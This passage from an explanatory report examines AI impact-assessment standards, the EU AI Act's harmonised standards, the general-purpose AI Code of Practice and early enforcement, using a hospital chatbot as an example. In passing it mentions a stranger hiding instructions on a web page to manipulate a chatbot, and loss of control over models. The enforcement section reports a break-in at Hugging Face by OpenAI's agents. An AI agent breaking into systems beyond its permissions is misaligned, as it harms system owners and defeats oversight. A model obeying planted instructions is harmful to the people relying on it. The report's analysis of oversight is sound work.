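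Repeating an assessment also takes staff time. Two pharmacists who each spend five minutes per reply on 500 replies need about 83 hours between them. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in less than a year. A hospital that repeated the full test after five such updates would use more than 400 hours, or about ten weeks of one pharmacist's time that could have been spent checking prescriptions.

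These arguments support a thorough study before the launch, but they justify doing no further assessment only if the system stays the same. The hospital could keep it nearly the same by staying on one dated version of the model, adding no tools and limiting who can use the chatbot. It still couldn't prevent a change in the law, and the developer would eventually retire the model. The cost argument is also much weaker if small changes get only the screening and a short test. A test of sixty questions about the worst harms would take the two pharmacists ten hours in total.

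A more serious objection is that people who assess the same system repeatedly stop thinking about it, copy last year's answers and change the date. Recent enforcement of the Digital Services Act gives this objection some support. On 3 December 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had not properly assessed or reduced the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta had identified the risk, yet it remained largely unchanged over the company's first four annual assessments. The Commission also faults Meta for not examining scammers' recurring tactics, such as AI-generated videos or pictures of public figures who seem to recommend an investment. Meta can still contest the findings. If Vergnolle is right that X's three reports did not mention Grok,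 they also support the objection.

But a single assessment would hardly have done better in either case. Meta would have described the scam risk only once, and X could not have covered Grok in a report written before Grok's arrival. Because the assessments were repeated, the Commission could at least compare four reports and see that the risk had stayed much the same.

The better reply to the objection is to change what people have to write. A form that asks "Is the risk still medium?" encourages people to just tick a box. The hospital could instead ask what has happened since the last assessment, which new evidence the reviewer looked at, and whether last year's measures worked. A reviewer who answered "no change" would have to support it with a test result or a count of complaints. The training that BSR emphasises would also help, because staff who understand why a sale or a product is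 risky can spot cases the form doesn't cover.

The hospital should also check the screening itself now and then. If the IT department has screened thirty changes and escalated none, the changes may all have been harmless, or somebody may be ticking "no" out of habit. A pharmacist could screen five of them again without seeing the original answers, then compare the results.

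## International standards for carrying out an assessment

The hospital worked out its assessment cycle for itself. If a second hospital does the same, the software company that supplies both will get two sets of questions about one chatbot, and nobody will be able to compare the answers. The purpose of a standard is to avoid this by setting down one agreed way of working. It can settle up to five things:

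| What a standard can settle | What this would give the hospital | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | The hospital and its supplier mean the same thing by "model" and "misuse" | Published standards |
| Process | An order of work, including when to assess again | Several published standards and guides |
| Documentation | A list of what the written assessment should contain | Published guidance and templates |
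| Measurement | Two laboratories that test the same chatbot get similar results | Mostly drafts |
| Acceptable results | A maximum rate of harmful replies | Left to each organisation |

A standard for bicycle helmets covers the last two rows, because it describes a drop test and limits the shock that may reach the head. The main international documents on AI assessment mostly go no further than the third row. A hospital could follow all these documents and still put a dangerous chatbot on its website, if it had assessed and documented the danger and found it acceptable by its own criteria.

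### What ISO/IEC 42005 recommends

ISO/IEC 42005, *AI system impact assessment*, was published in May 2025 and is the standard that deals most directly with impact assessment. ISO and IEC are international bodies whose members are national standards organisations, and their joint committee on AI wrote the standard. It has one main clause on organising an assessment and another on documenting it. Its five annexes include a list of harms and benefits and an example template. The final draft, from January 2025, has the same clause headings and applies to any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI, so a hospital and a software company could both use it.

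The draft sets no dates or intervals for assessments. Each organisation should decide when to assess, how thoroughly, and when it can reuse an earlier assessment. It can use a short assessment to find out which systems need a full one, so the hospital could keep its five screening questions. An organisation that assesses only "high-risk" systems should record what it counts as high-risk.

For repeat assessments, the draft lists changes that should make an organisation consider starting again. They include:

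- a new intended use, or new users
- different customer expectations
- changes to the system's data, type, complexity or performance
- a new operating environment
- changes in the law, contracts, internal policies, locations or the people with an interest in the system.

The list covers most of the hospital's own triggers, including the new law on patients' messages and the maternity clinic. The reassessment should also come before the change takes effect, which would have been the right time to examine Grok's image editing. But a list of changes misses small impacts that accumulate while everything stays the same. The wording "should consider" is also weak, because a hospital that briefly considers reassessing and decides against it has followed the recommendation.

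The draft defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that the developer or provider didn't intend but that "can result from readily predictable behaviour of intended users". A note adds that these users include elderly people, children and people with disabilities. A patient who types in symptoms and asks what is wrong is a clear case, because the hospital has ruled out diagnoses but can easily predict that patients will ask for them. The definition comes from an older ISO/IEC guide on safety. It works less well when the problem comes from someone other than an intended user, such as a stranger who hides instructions on a web page to manipulate the chatbot, or the husband who reads his wife's messages. The hospital can record both cases under other headings, but an assessor who looked only for "misuse" in this sense could miss them.

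The headings for the written assessment are more concrete. For the hospital, they might produce something like this:

| Heading | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| The system, its purpose, and its intended and unintended uses | Answers questions about fasting, medicines and entrances; must not diagnose, though patients will ask |
| Data and their quality | Hospital leaflets, which a pharmacist checked in March; the model's training text is unknown |
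| Algorithms and models | A small medical model, with its version number |
| Deployment environment, including places and languages | The hospital's website, in Swedish and Somali, day and night |
| Interested parties | Patients, relatives who read replies aloud, nurses, interpreters |
| Benefits, harms, failures and foreseeable misuse | 4% of Somali replies were harmful in the test, and few Somali speakers ring the ward to check |
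| Measures to address harms and benefits | An interpreter approves standard answers; a nurse deals with the rest |

The heading on languages is especially useful here, because the hospital can take it as a warning if the supplier can write only "Swedish" under it. The word "unknown" in the second row shows a limit of any documentation standard. The hospital can learn from the standard what to ask for, but the model developer can still refuse to answer.

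Nobody can properly certify the hospital against ISO/IEC 42005, because an auditor needs criteria that an organisation either meets or fails, and this standard gives recommendations. ISO's drafting rules use "should" for recommendations and "shall" for requirements. A certificate from a consultant would confirm only that the hospital had followed optional advice.

### Management systems and risk management

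ISO/IEC 42005 belongs to a small family of standards that are easy to confuse because they have similar numbers and all mention risks to people.

| Standard | Subject | Question for the hospital | Certification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | AI management systems | Do we have the people, rules and records to run AI responsibly? | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) | AI risk management | What could AI do to our aims as a hospital? | No, guidance |
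| ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) | AI impact assessment | What could this chatbot do to patients? | No, guidance |
| ISO/IEC 38507 (2022) | Governance of AI | What does the board have to decide and oversee? | No, guidance |

A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities, resources and internal checks an organisation uses to run part of its work. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for a management system for AI, including a requirement to assess the impact of AI systems. An organisation must therefore do impact assessments to be certified to ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC 42005 has an annex on how to use the two standards together.

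Suppose the software company has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. An auditor has checked that it has a process for impact assessments, that somebody is responsible for it, and that the company deals with problems it finds. The certificate covers how the company works, not the chatbot itself, and the auditor has probably not tested the chatbot's answers to questions in Somali about blood thinners. The certificate is still of some use to the hospital, since a company with good records and a named person in charge is more likely to answer questions about its model.

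ISO/IEC 23894 adapts ISO 31000, a general standard that defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. This definition takes the organisation's point of view, whereas an impact assessment starts from the patient's. The hospital can add the results of an impact assessment to the overall list of risks its managers review. If it used only ISO/IEC 23894, it could still consider patients thoroughly, but it would have to take care not to treat them only as people who might bring claims against it.

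### NIST's framework

The closest American equivalent is the AI Risk Management Framework. The twelve risk headings in the hospital's list of harms come from its companion profile. The framework has four functions. "Govern" means setting responsibilities and rules, such as who at the hospital can switch the chatbot off. "Map" means establishing what the system is for and whom it could affect. "Measure" means testing the system and otherwise analysing the risks, and "manage" means deciding which risks to deal with first, acting on them and responding to incidents.

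arc42's *NIST AI RMF*, a summary on a website about software quality, describes the framework as a process that organisations adapt, without a fixed set of controls. This makes it usable for a hospital and a bank alike. It also means that two hospitals could both report that they had completed the "measure" function, one with 500 marked replies and the other with a meeting.

NIST is revising the 2023 version of the framework and planning a new profile that will suggest risk management practices to critical infrastructure operators who use AI. It published a concept note for the profile in April 2026. NIST's topic page on AI, now titled "Super intelligence", still listed the framework at the end of September 2026.

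### The OECD's guidance

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* in February 2026. Due diligence here means the work a company does to find and deal with harm connected with its business, including harm that involves its suppliers and customers. The OECD recommends the same six steps in every industry:

1. Build responsible conduct into policies and management systems.
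2. Identify and assess actual and possible harm.
3. Stop, prevent or reduce the harm.
4. Track the results.
5. Tell people how the company has dealt with the harm.
6. Provide a remedy, or help others to provide one, where appropriate.

The guidance is broader than ISO/IEC 42005 because its sixth step covers remedies, for which the standard has no separate heading. This is the most important step for the patients who received harmful advice in Somali.

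The guidance distinguishes suppliers of inputs such as data and computing, companies that develop and deploy AI, and companies in other industries that use it. It gives practical examples for each step. One useful example is that companies should ask whether their own purchasing practices make it hard for suppliers to behave responsibly. If the hospital insisted on a new model within two weeks at the lowest possible price, it would be partly to blame for a hurried test in Somali.

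Each step begins with a table that shows where other frameworks overlap with it. The table for the first step lists 18 frameworks, including the EU's AI Act, NIST's framework, and guidelines from Japan and Singapore. A company that already follows ISO/IEC 42001 can use the tables to see which work it can reuse. The OECD warns that the tables are "not an equivalency framework", because the documents differ in scope and expectations.

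The tables also need some care. For the second step, they cite clause 5.8 of ISO/IEC 42005, "Actual and potential impacts". In the published standard, clause 5.8 covers performing the assessment, and impacts are in clause 6.8 under a slightly different title. The OECD probably worked from an earlier draft. The error is minor, but tables that cover so many documents will go out of date whenever one of them changes, and NIST is already rewriting its framework.

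OECD Watch, a network of civil society organisations, campaigned for two years for stronger guidance. It considers the final text useful because the guidance applies the OECD's risk-based approach to AI, but has three main criticisms. The guidance doesn't list and illustrate the wide range of harms that AI can do to people, workers and the environment. It doesn't single out governments as users, and possible misusers, of AI. And it implies, rather than spells out, the gaps in other standards and laws, particularly on consultation and remedy.

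The first criticism seems fair. The guidance has a box of potentially high-risk uses, but a hospital that knows a use is risky still needs to know who could be hurt and how. The second is a little harsh, since the guidance mentions law enforcement and intelligence agencies among the users a company should think about, and warns that public as well as private actors may exploit AI systems. The third is the most important for anyone who relies on the tables. A company that finds its chosen standard beside a step may conclude it has finished that step, even if the standard covers only half of it.

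### The argument for judging outcomes

All of these documents concentrate on how an organisation works. *A First-Principles Based Risk Assessment Framework and the IEEE P3396 Standard* (Tong, Cortês and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is the wrong emphasis for generative AI. The paper sets out the reasoning behind P3396, a recommended practice on AI risk planned by the IEEE, an association of engineers. Tong, Cortês and their colleagues hold posts in the IEEE's standards groups.

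They distinguish process risk, which comes from how people build or run a system, from outcome risk, which comes from what the system produces and what happens next. Biased training data and poor testing are process risks, and a patient's injury is an outcome. A developer can document everything and still release a model that gives harmful advice, while a carelessly built system may do little damage if its output is harmless. Since a flaw in the process matters mainly because of the harm it could lead to, Tong and colleagues conclude that assessors should start with the output and ask how it could hurt someone and who could prevent that. They sort outputs into four types:

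| Type of output | Hospital example | Main danger | What the deployer should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception: realistic images, sound or video | A generated video of a surgeon | Deception | Enforce rules on acceptable use |
| Knowledge: facts and answers | "The ward is on the third floor" | False information | Keep to suitable topics, warn users, link to sources |
| Decision or action plan | "Stop taking the tablet tonight" | Injury, unfair treatment | Test in the actual setting, have people check |
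| Control tokens: passwords, keys, commands | A command that cancels an appointment | Leaks, unauthorised actions | Limit what the system can do alone, review its actions |

The scheme is helpful for a chatbot with many uses. The hospital's chatbot falls outside the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, yet it can tell a patient to stop taking a medicine. Such an output belongs to the third type and calls for testing and supervision. Tong and colleagues accept that the types overlap. "You must fast for six hours", for example, is both a fact and an instruction.

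A more serious difficulty is that the hospital has to decide before launch, when there are no outcomes to judge. It can test the output, but a test of 500 questions will usually miss a rare failure. It therefore has to rely partly on evidence about the process, such as who checked the leaflets and whether the supplier can restore the old model. Some effects also don't come from any particular output. For example, the interpreters could lose working hours even if every reply was correct.

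Tong and colleagues also list process factors for each type of output, so their disagreement with ISO is partly about emphasis. They don't test whether assessors who use their four types find more harms than others do. Their main point is still a good one, because an assessor following any of the process standards wouldn't discover that the Somali replies are worse unless somebody also tested them. Assessors can judge outcomes comparably only if they agree on how to test.

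### Testing standards in 2026

The testing standard that the hospital needs most, ISO's *Testing of AI — Part 8*, was still unfinished in mid-2026. It applies to systems that answer text prompts with text. A working group has prepared a draft that covers safety, red teaming, and ways to interpret and document test results. Singapore put the proposal forward in April 2026 at a committee meeting attended by more than 250 AI experts, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026).

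Part 2 of the series (ISO, 2025), published in November 2025, explains how to apply existing software testing standards to AI and how to choose tests according to a system's risks. Part 3, on verification and validation, reached a late draft in 2026 (ISO, *Testing of AI*, 2026). Work on Part 7, on red teaming, began in April 2025, according to *Testing of AI*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. That work was still under way in August 2026.

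In January 2026, NIST asked for comments on a draft guide to automated benchmark tests, which covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, says that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". Another NIST document proposes a statistical method that often estimates the uncertainty in benchmark scores more precisely, and illustrates it with results from 22 models. NIST's newest draft is about uplift, meaning how much AI improves people's ability to do something. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) appeared on 24 November, and the public can comment until 22 February 2027.

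One finished document, *Best Practice* (2026), came out in July. It was published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the EU, the UK, the US and Japan. *Best Practice* gives outside evaluators guidance on tests that software marks. Its advice on defining what to measure and on checking automatic marks against human judgement largely agrees with the research described earlier.

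It advises evaluators comparing two models to always mark the answers in the same way, though they may not want to ask the questions in the same way. A prompt that suits one model can make another look worse than it is. If the hospital wants to know the best that each model can do, it should find a good prompt for each. To find out what patients will get, it should use questions as patients type them, since patients won't try several versions of a question to find the best one.

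The guidance leaves out red teaming, tests of AI agents, uplift studies and the interpretation of results. The network says it may address these areas in future publications, and starting with automated tests is reasonable because new evaluators will probably run them first. But the document warns that automation can lead evaluators to test whatever a machine can score easily. Standards could have the same effect on a larger scale if easily automated tests get official guidance years before the others.

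### How much to standardise

Skoric, Sileno and Ghebreab (2024) make a good case for common criteria in *Roles of Standardised Criteria in Assessing Societal Impact of AI*. They cite a review of 38 methods of AI impact assessment that differed widely in their procedures and the issues they covered. There is no agreement on what makes an assessment good, and without norms, developers may put their own interests first. A template for the process would limit their freedom to do so.

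Skoric and colleagues group their criteria under five headings: the norms behind the assessment, the rules of procedure, the rating method, the involvement of affected people, and oversight. A reviewer who knows little about language models could use these to question the hospital's assessment, for example by asking which Somali speakers took part and who checked the result. The criteria come from earlier research on privacy, health, environmental and human rights assessments. The paper doesn't test whether assessments that meet them prevent more harm.

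Common documents would also save work. If the software company has 40 hospitals as customers and needs two days to answer each one's questionnaire, it will spend 80 working days on them. With one shared form, it could spend two days on the common answers and half a day on each hospital's circumstances, for a total of 22 days. The saving would be largest for small suppliers and small hospitals, which otherwise might not do the work at all.

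Comparability is a weaker argument for the present standards than for future ones. If two hospitals follow ISO/IEC 42005, a reader can find the section on languages in both assessments, but can't compare a harmful reply rate of 1% at one hospital with 2% at the other, because the hospitals may have used different test questions and defined "harmful" differently.

A shared test would solve this, but agreeing on one too early could do damage. If a committee had chosen medical exam questions as the measure of a chatbot's safety a few years ago, suppliers would have worked to raise their chatbots' exam scores. But the British study described earlier found that such scores poorly predict how well people do with a model's help. A poor test is also hard to withdraw once buyers ask for a particular score on it.

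This risk is much smaller for vocabulary, process and documentation. Advice to reassess when a system gets new users should still make sense whatever model the hospital uses in 2030. Standards bodies can reduce the risk for measurement by keeping documents provisional. NIST does this with its drafts, and ISO is issuing the AI testing series as technical specifications, a category it uses for subjects that are still developing.

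Even a sensible process can become box-ticking. A template helps reviewers notice empty sections, but it also makes sections full of copied phrases look finished. Hospitals could reduce this problem by asking for the evidence behind each entry, as with the hospital's ratings, although a standard cannot ensure that anyone reads that evidence.

The objection about values deserves more attention, because choices that look technical can decide whose interests count. The final draft of ISO/IEC 42005 lists an organisation's "risk appetite" among the internal factors that can shape its assessment process. When a hospital assesses a chatbot for patients, its own willingness to take risks can therefore shape the process, even though the patients bear most of the risk. A more obvious example is the US government's instruction to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from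 NIST's framework. Including these topics and removing them both reflect political judgements.

Technical committees are poorly placed to decide alone which results are acceptable. ISO and IEC ask people to send feedback through their national standards body, a route that few interpreters or patients are likely to know about. This is a reason for committees to leave such decisions to bodies that answer to the public, or at least to state openly where they have made a choice about values. It gives them little reason to avoid common definitions or a common list of documents.

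Access to the texts is a simpler problem. ISO charges 181 Swiss francs for the 39-page ISO/IEC 42005 and 159 for the 34-page testing standard from November 2025. A hospital can afford this, but the charity that works with undocumented patients may not want to spend 340 francs to check whether the hospital followed the advice. Even if it buys a copy, copyright prevents it from posting the text online for its members. NIST and the OECD publish their documents for free, which makes them easier for outsiders to use, even where the ISO text is more detailed.

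## How law gives assessment standards force

No law requires organisations to follow ISO/IEC 42005. But legislators can give a voluntary standard considerable force by writing a general duty into law and presuming that a company that follows the standard has met that duty. The EU has used this method for ordinary products since 1985, and the AI Act extends it to AI.

### From a voluntary text to a practical duty

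The hospital's triage system, which suggests whom a nurse should see first, is a high-risk system under the Act. Its provider must have a quality management system, control the risks to patients, and meet requirements on data, accuracy and human oversight. The Act states most of these duties in general terms. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes harmonised standards as a translation of such requirements into technical specifications. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission explained how a text acquires this status:

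1. The Commission asks a recognised European standards body to write a standard for particular legal requirements. For AI, it asked CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations.
2. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the text. Commission officials attend as observers but don't vote or write.
3. The Commission checks whether the finished standard does what the law and the request require.
4. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.
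5. From then on, authorities presume that a provider who follows the standard complies with the requirements it covers.
6. The European Parliament or a member state can object later, and the Commission can then keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

The fifth step is the "presumption of conformity", which means that a provider that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the law unless an authority proves otherwise. A company that uses its own method has to show that the method is good enough, perhaps to authorities in eight countries if it sells there. A large company with a legal department might do that, but a small software company almost certainly won't, so for small companies the voluntary standard works much like a rule.

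Under Article 43 of the Act, a provider of biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, may assess its own system if it fully applies the harmonised standards. Otherwise, an outside body must do the assessment.

The presumption of conformity covers only what the standard covers. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives no such presumption under the Act, because the Official Journal doesn't list that standard.

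### One finished standard

The first harmonised standard for the AI Act is EN 18286:2026, on quality management. According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of digital regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and a Commission decision published in the Official Journal of 14 October gave it legal effect. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that the standard sets requirements for organisations that provide AI systems, in any sector. The hospital, which only uses the triage system, is therefore not its main audience.

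EN 18286 corresponds to Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers to have written procedures for matters such as design, testing, data, incident reports and record-keeping. The hospital could ask the provider who reviews test results before an update and what happens when a customer reports a dangerous suggestion. A provider that follows the standard should have an answer to both questions, but the standard doesn't set a maximum acceptable number of dangerous suggestions.

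The standard closest to risk assessment is prEN 18228, on AI risk management. The prefix "prEN" marks it as a draft European standard. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only the quality management standard as published and all the others as under development.

This gap is more serious because Article 9 leaves a lot open. Providers must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them, and reduce them until the remaining risk is "acceptable", which the Act doesn't define. A good risk management standard could specify what evidence a provider needs and which people it should consider, but a standard that covers exam marking, border control and emergency triage can hardly set one maximum error rate for all of them. Providers will probably still have to make most of the judgement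 about what is acceptable.

CEN and CENELEC have missed two deadlines, in April and August 2025. According to *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), their technical boards agreed in October 2025 to have a small group of experts already active in the committee finish six of the most delayed drafts. The aim was to have the standards ready by the end of 2026, but with a few weeks left, it looks unlikely that all of them will be.

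If the standards are never delivered or are inadequate, Article 41 lets the Commission write its own "common specifications", which give the same presumption of conformity.

### The amended timetable

The late standards helped to delay the law. The rules for the high-risk uses in Annex III should have applied from August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027. The European Union's amending regulation of 8 July 2026 gives the delayed standards as one reason why compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. It moved the first date by 16 months and the second by 12:

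| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models; most penalties, but no fines yet for these developers |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining rules, and their enforcement |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material; a transparency duty for some generative systems that were already on the market |
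| 2 August 2027 | Each member state should have a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting for trying out AI systems |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses in Annex III, including the fundamental rights impact assessment |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

There was a reasonable case for the delay. Without standards, a small provider would have had to guess what "acceptable" means, pay lawyers to defend the guess, and perhaps start again when the standard came out. But the delay also means that a hospital can use a triage system on patients for 16 more months without the protections the Act was supposed to bring. It is also uncomfortable that private committees can help to postpone the date a law takes effect by working slowly.

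The ban that began on 2 December 2026 effectively requires an assessment, although it doesn't use the word. It covers AI systems made to produce such images, and systems made for other purposes if the images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A company that adds image editing to a chatbot, as X did with Grok, therefore has to work out in advance how people could misuse it. The regulation lists possible safeguards, such as cleaning the training data and filtering the output. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. The provider again decides what counts as sufficiently unlikely, though an authority may later disagree.

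Another amendment helps with fairness tests. Data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data, such as ethnic origin. The original Act made an exception only for providers of high-risk systems that needed the data to find and correct bias. The exception now also covers deployers and other AI systems, provided that using the data is strictly necessary and the same safeguards apply. The hospital could rely on it if it had no other way to find out whether patients of Somali origin get worse advice.

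### Who writes the standards?

The AI standards will influence how companies judge risks to people's rights, so who helps write them matters more than it does for most product standards, which deal with matters such as the strength of a cable. In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, complained to the Ombudsman that the Commission had not done enough to make the standard-setting process transparent, inclusive and accountable.

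The campaigners based their argument on two court rulings. In 2016, the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in 2024 it ruled that there is an overriding public interest in access to finished standards. The campaigners concluded that the process of writing them should be open too. They wanted the Commission to publish the experts' employers, the clients of any consultants among them, and the minutes and working documents. They also argued that a few large companies dominate the work.

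In January 2025, the European Commission (2025) told the campaign group that it wasn't responsible for the content of the standards or for how CEN and CENELEC produce them. In its later reply to the Ombudsman, it accepted a duty to monitor the work in detail. It described seven officials who follow the committee, progress reports every six months, and a review of all the drafts by about a dozen officials in February 2025. But it maintained that standardisation is a private activity and that it may not interfere in the technical content of a standard that meets the law's requirements. When the group asked for the experts' affiliations and one working group's minutes, the Commission replied that it had no documents showing the affiliations and didn't receive the minutes directly.

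By April 2026, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, thought the Commission's monitoring role had become clearer but the question of transparency was still open. In her letter, published as the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she points out that the 2024 ruling took no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants.

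Anjinho decided the case on 25 November 2026 and announced the result two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026). According to the case summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), she found no maladministration. She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and that it is working to involve civil society more. She still encouraged the Commission to use its existing means to make the standards bodies more transparent, and made several suggestions.

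The finding clears the Commission of bad administration, but it doesn't mean that outsiders can follow what JTC 21 does. For example, if the risk management standard includes a generous definition of acceptable risk, a patients' group can read the finished definition but may never learn whether the expert who proposed it works for a hospital, a university or a company that sells triage systems.

Experts may speak more frankly about their employers' failures if nobody publishes what they say. That is a good reason to withhold a verbatim record, but a poor reason to withhold the employers' names. The plan to speed up the work also makes the process less open, because the small group finishes its drafts before the working groups see them, and then only for information and final comments. This leaves less time for a charity with one part-time expert to respond.

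The European Commission has proposed replacing the 2012 regulation that governs European standard-setting. Adach (2026) welcomes the proposal in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, a comment for the think tank OpenForum Europe. Legislators could use the proposal to settle which documents the public may see.

### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The developer of the model behind the hospital's chatbot has separate duties. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms that can spread through the many products built on a model. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

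No harmonised standard covers this work, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested one, according to European Parliament Research. The Commission instead points developers to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Developers that sign the Code can use it to show compliance, but they don't get the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard. Those that don't sign must show compliance with the Act in some other way. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which covers systemic risks.

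Under that chapter, as published in 2025, a developer works roughly as follows:

1. **Write a framework.** The developer describes in advance how it will assess and reduce systemic risks, and at which points in a model's development it will run lighter checks.
2. **Identify the risks.** Four are compulsory: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The developer must also look for others, for example risks to public health or fundamental rights.
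3. **Analyse each risk.** It gathers research and incident data, tests the model, works out scenarios in which the harm could happen, and estimates severity and probability. The estimate can be a number or a description.
4. **Decide whether the risks are acceptable.** It compares the results with risk tiers that it has defined beforehand, mostly in terms of what the model can do, and allows a safety margin. If a risk is too high, it has to add safeguards, restrict the model or hold it back.
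5. **Report.** It sends the Commission's AI Office a report on the model, with the reasons for releasing it, normally by the time of release.
6. **Update.** It revises the report when there are grounds to think that the reasons no longer hold. For its most capable models, it does so at least every six months. It reviews the framework itself every year.

It must also report serious incidents, within two to fifteen days depending on the kind of harm.

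A hypothetical developer worried about cyberattacks might define a risk tier as "can break into a small company's network without expert help", find that its new model succeeds in one attempt out of twenty, and release the model with a filter that blocks such requests. The Code requires it to document all of this, which is a real improvement on releasing the model without assessing it. But the developer chose the wording of the tier, the size of the safety margin and the test of the filter, so a competitor could follow the same six steps and set its limit at one success out of two.

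The Code requires outside evaluators to test the model as well as the developer, with two main exceptions. The developer doesn't need outside evaluators if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process, or if the developer has searched early and openly and found nobody qualified. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

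Both exceptions are sensible, since a slightly cheaper version of a well-tested model hardly needs a second full examination, and a shortage of biosecurity experts isn't the developer's fault. The first deserves more attention because a finding that a model is "similarly safe" can also exempt the developer from the six-monthly updates and from publishing a summary of its report. The developer makes this comparison itself, at least initially, so a mistaken finding would remove several of the checks that could have revealed the mistake.

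Six months is also long enough for the time horizons of leading models to more than triple, at the rate METR reported in November. The duty to update a report when its reasons weaken is therefore more important than the fixed date, but it depends on somebody at the company noticing that they have weakened and saying so.

The chapter does little for the hospital. Wrong fasting times in Somali aren't among the four compulsory risks, and a developer could reasonably leave them out, though it would have more reason to include them if every hospital in the country depended on the same model. The chatbot isn't a high-risk system either, so neither of the Act's two main sets of rules clearly covers the error, and someone is still most likely to catch it in the hospital's own assessment.

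### Who is responsible inside the company

Eight people at a developer can each assume that one of the others has the authority to stop a release. Commitment 8 of the Code tries to prevent this, and the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study published on 28 October, interprets it. The developer has to allocate four responsibilities and describe the allocation in its framework. At a large company they might look like this:

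| Responsibility | The job | Who might do it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk oversight | Supervise how the company assesses and reduces risks | A committee of the board |
| Risk ownership | Manage the risks of a model and respond to incidents | The executive in charge of the model |
| Risk support and monitoring | Help the owner, and check the owner's work | A chief risk officer who doesn't run a product |
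| Risk assurance | Tell the board whether the whole process works | The head of internal audit |

The separation matters because the executive responsible for the risk usually wants the model released on time. If nobody fills the roles in the third and fourth rows, the board hears about the risks only from that executive. OpenAI released its GPT-4o update even though its testers thought it felt slightly off. A risk officer might have made the same decision, but their job would have included asking about the testers' unease.

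The Code also requires the developer to give the people in these jobs staff, money, information and computing power. A risk officer who relies on the product team for computing time to test the product has little independence. The developer must also promote a healthy risk culture, in which these people take a reasoned and balanced approach to risk, though this is much harder to verify than a budget.

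The study concentrates on the four responsibilities, which it identifies as most in need of clarification. It applies legal analysis to the Code's wording, context and purpose, compares the Code with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and turns the result into a checklist. The checklist can help developers comply, but it is an interpretation, and a court could read the commitment differently.

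### What the Commission can do

The Commission and national authorities began to enforce the Act on 2 August 2026, as EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports. National authorities supervise most AI systems and will supervise the hospital's triage system once the high-risk rules apply. The Commission supervises general-purpose models.

Under the Act, the Commission can demand documents and information from a developer, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to test it, and require the developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the EU market. Fines go up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. These powers took effect a year after the duties did, and during that year breaking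 the rules carried no fine.

So far, the Commission has mainly asked questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information after recent safety incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It wants to know how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have since changed their risk assessment and security. On 4 December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

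An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, welcomes the requests for information but points out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. Its organisers want the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims, for instance about computing power and test results. They seem right, because a request for information can only bring out what the company knows and is willing to write down. The power to test a model can reveal more, but only if the Commission has people who can design a better test than the developer's own.

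### Three American laws

The United States has no equivalent of the harmonised standard, and three state laws use other means to make voluntary practice a legal duty. Two apply to the largest developers, and the third applies to organisations that use AI to make decisions about people.

| Law | Main duty | Status | Left to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report on new models and serious incidents | In force since January 2026 | Which level of risk is acceptable, and how to test for it |
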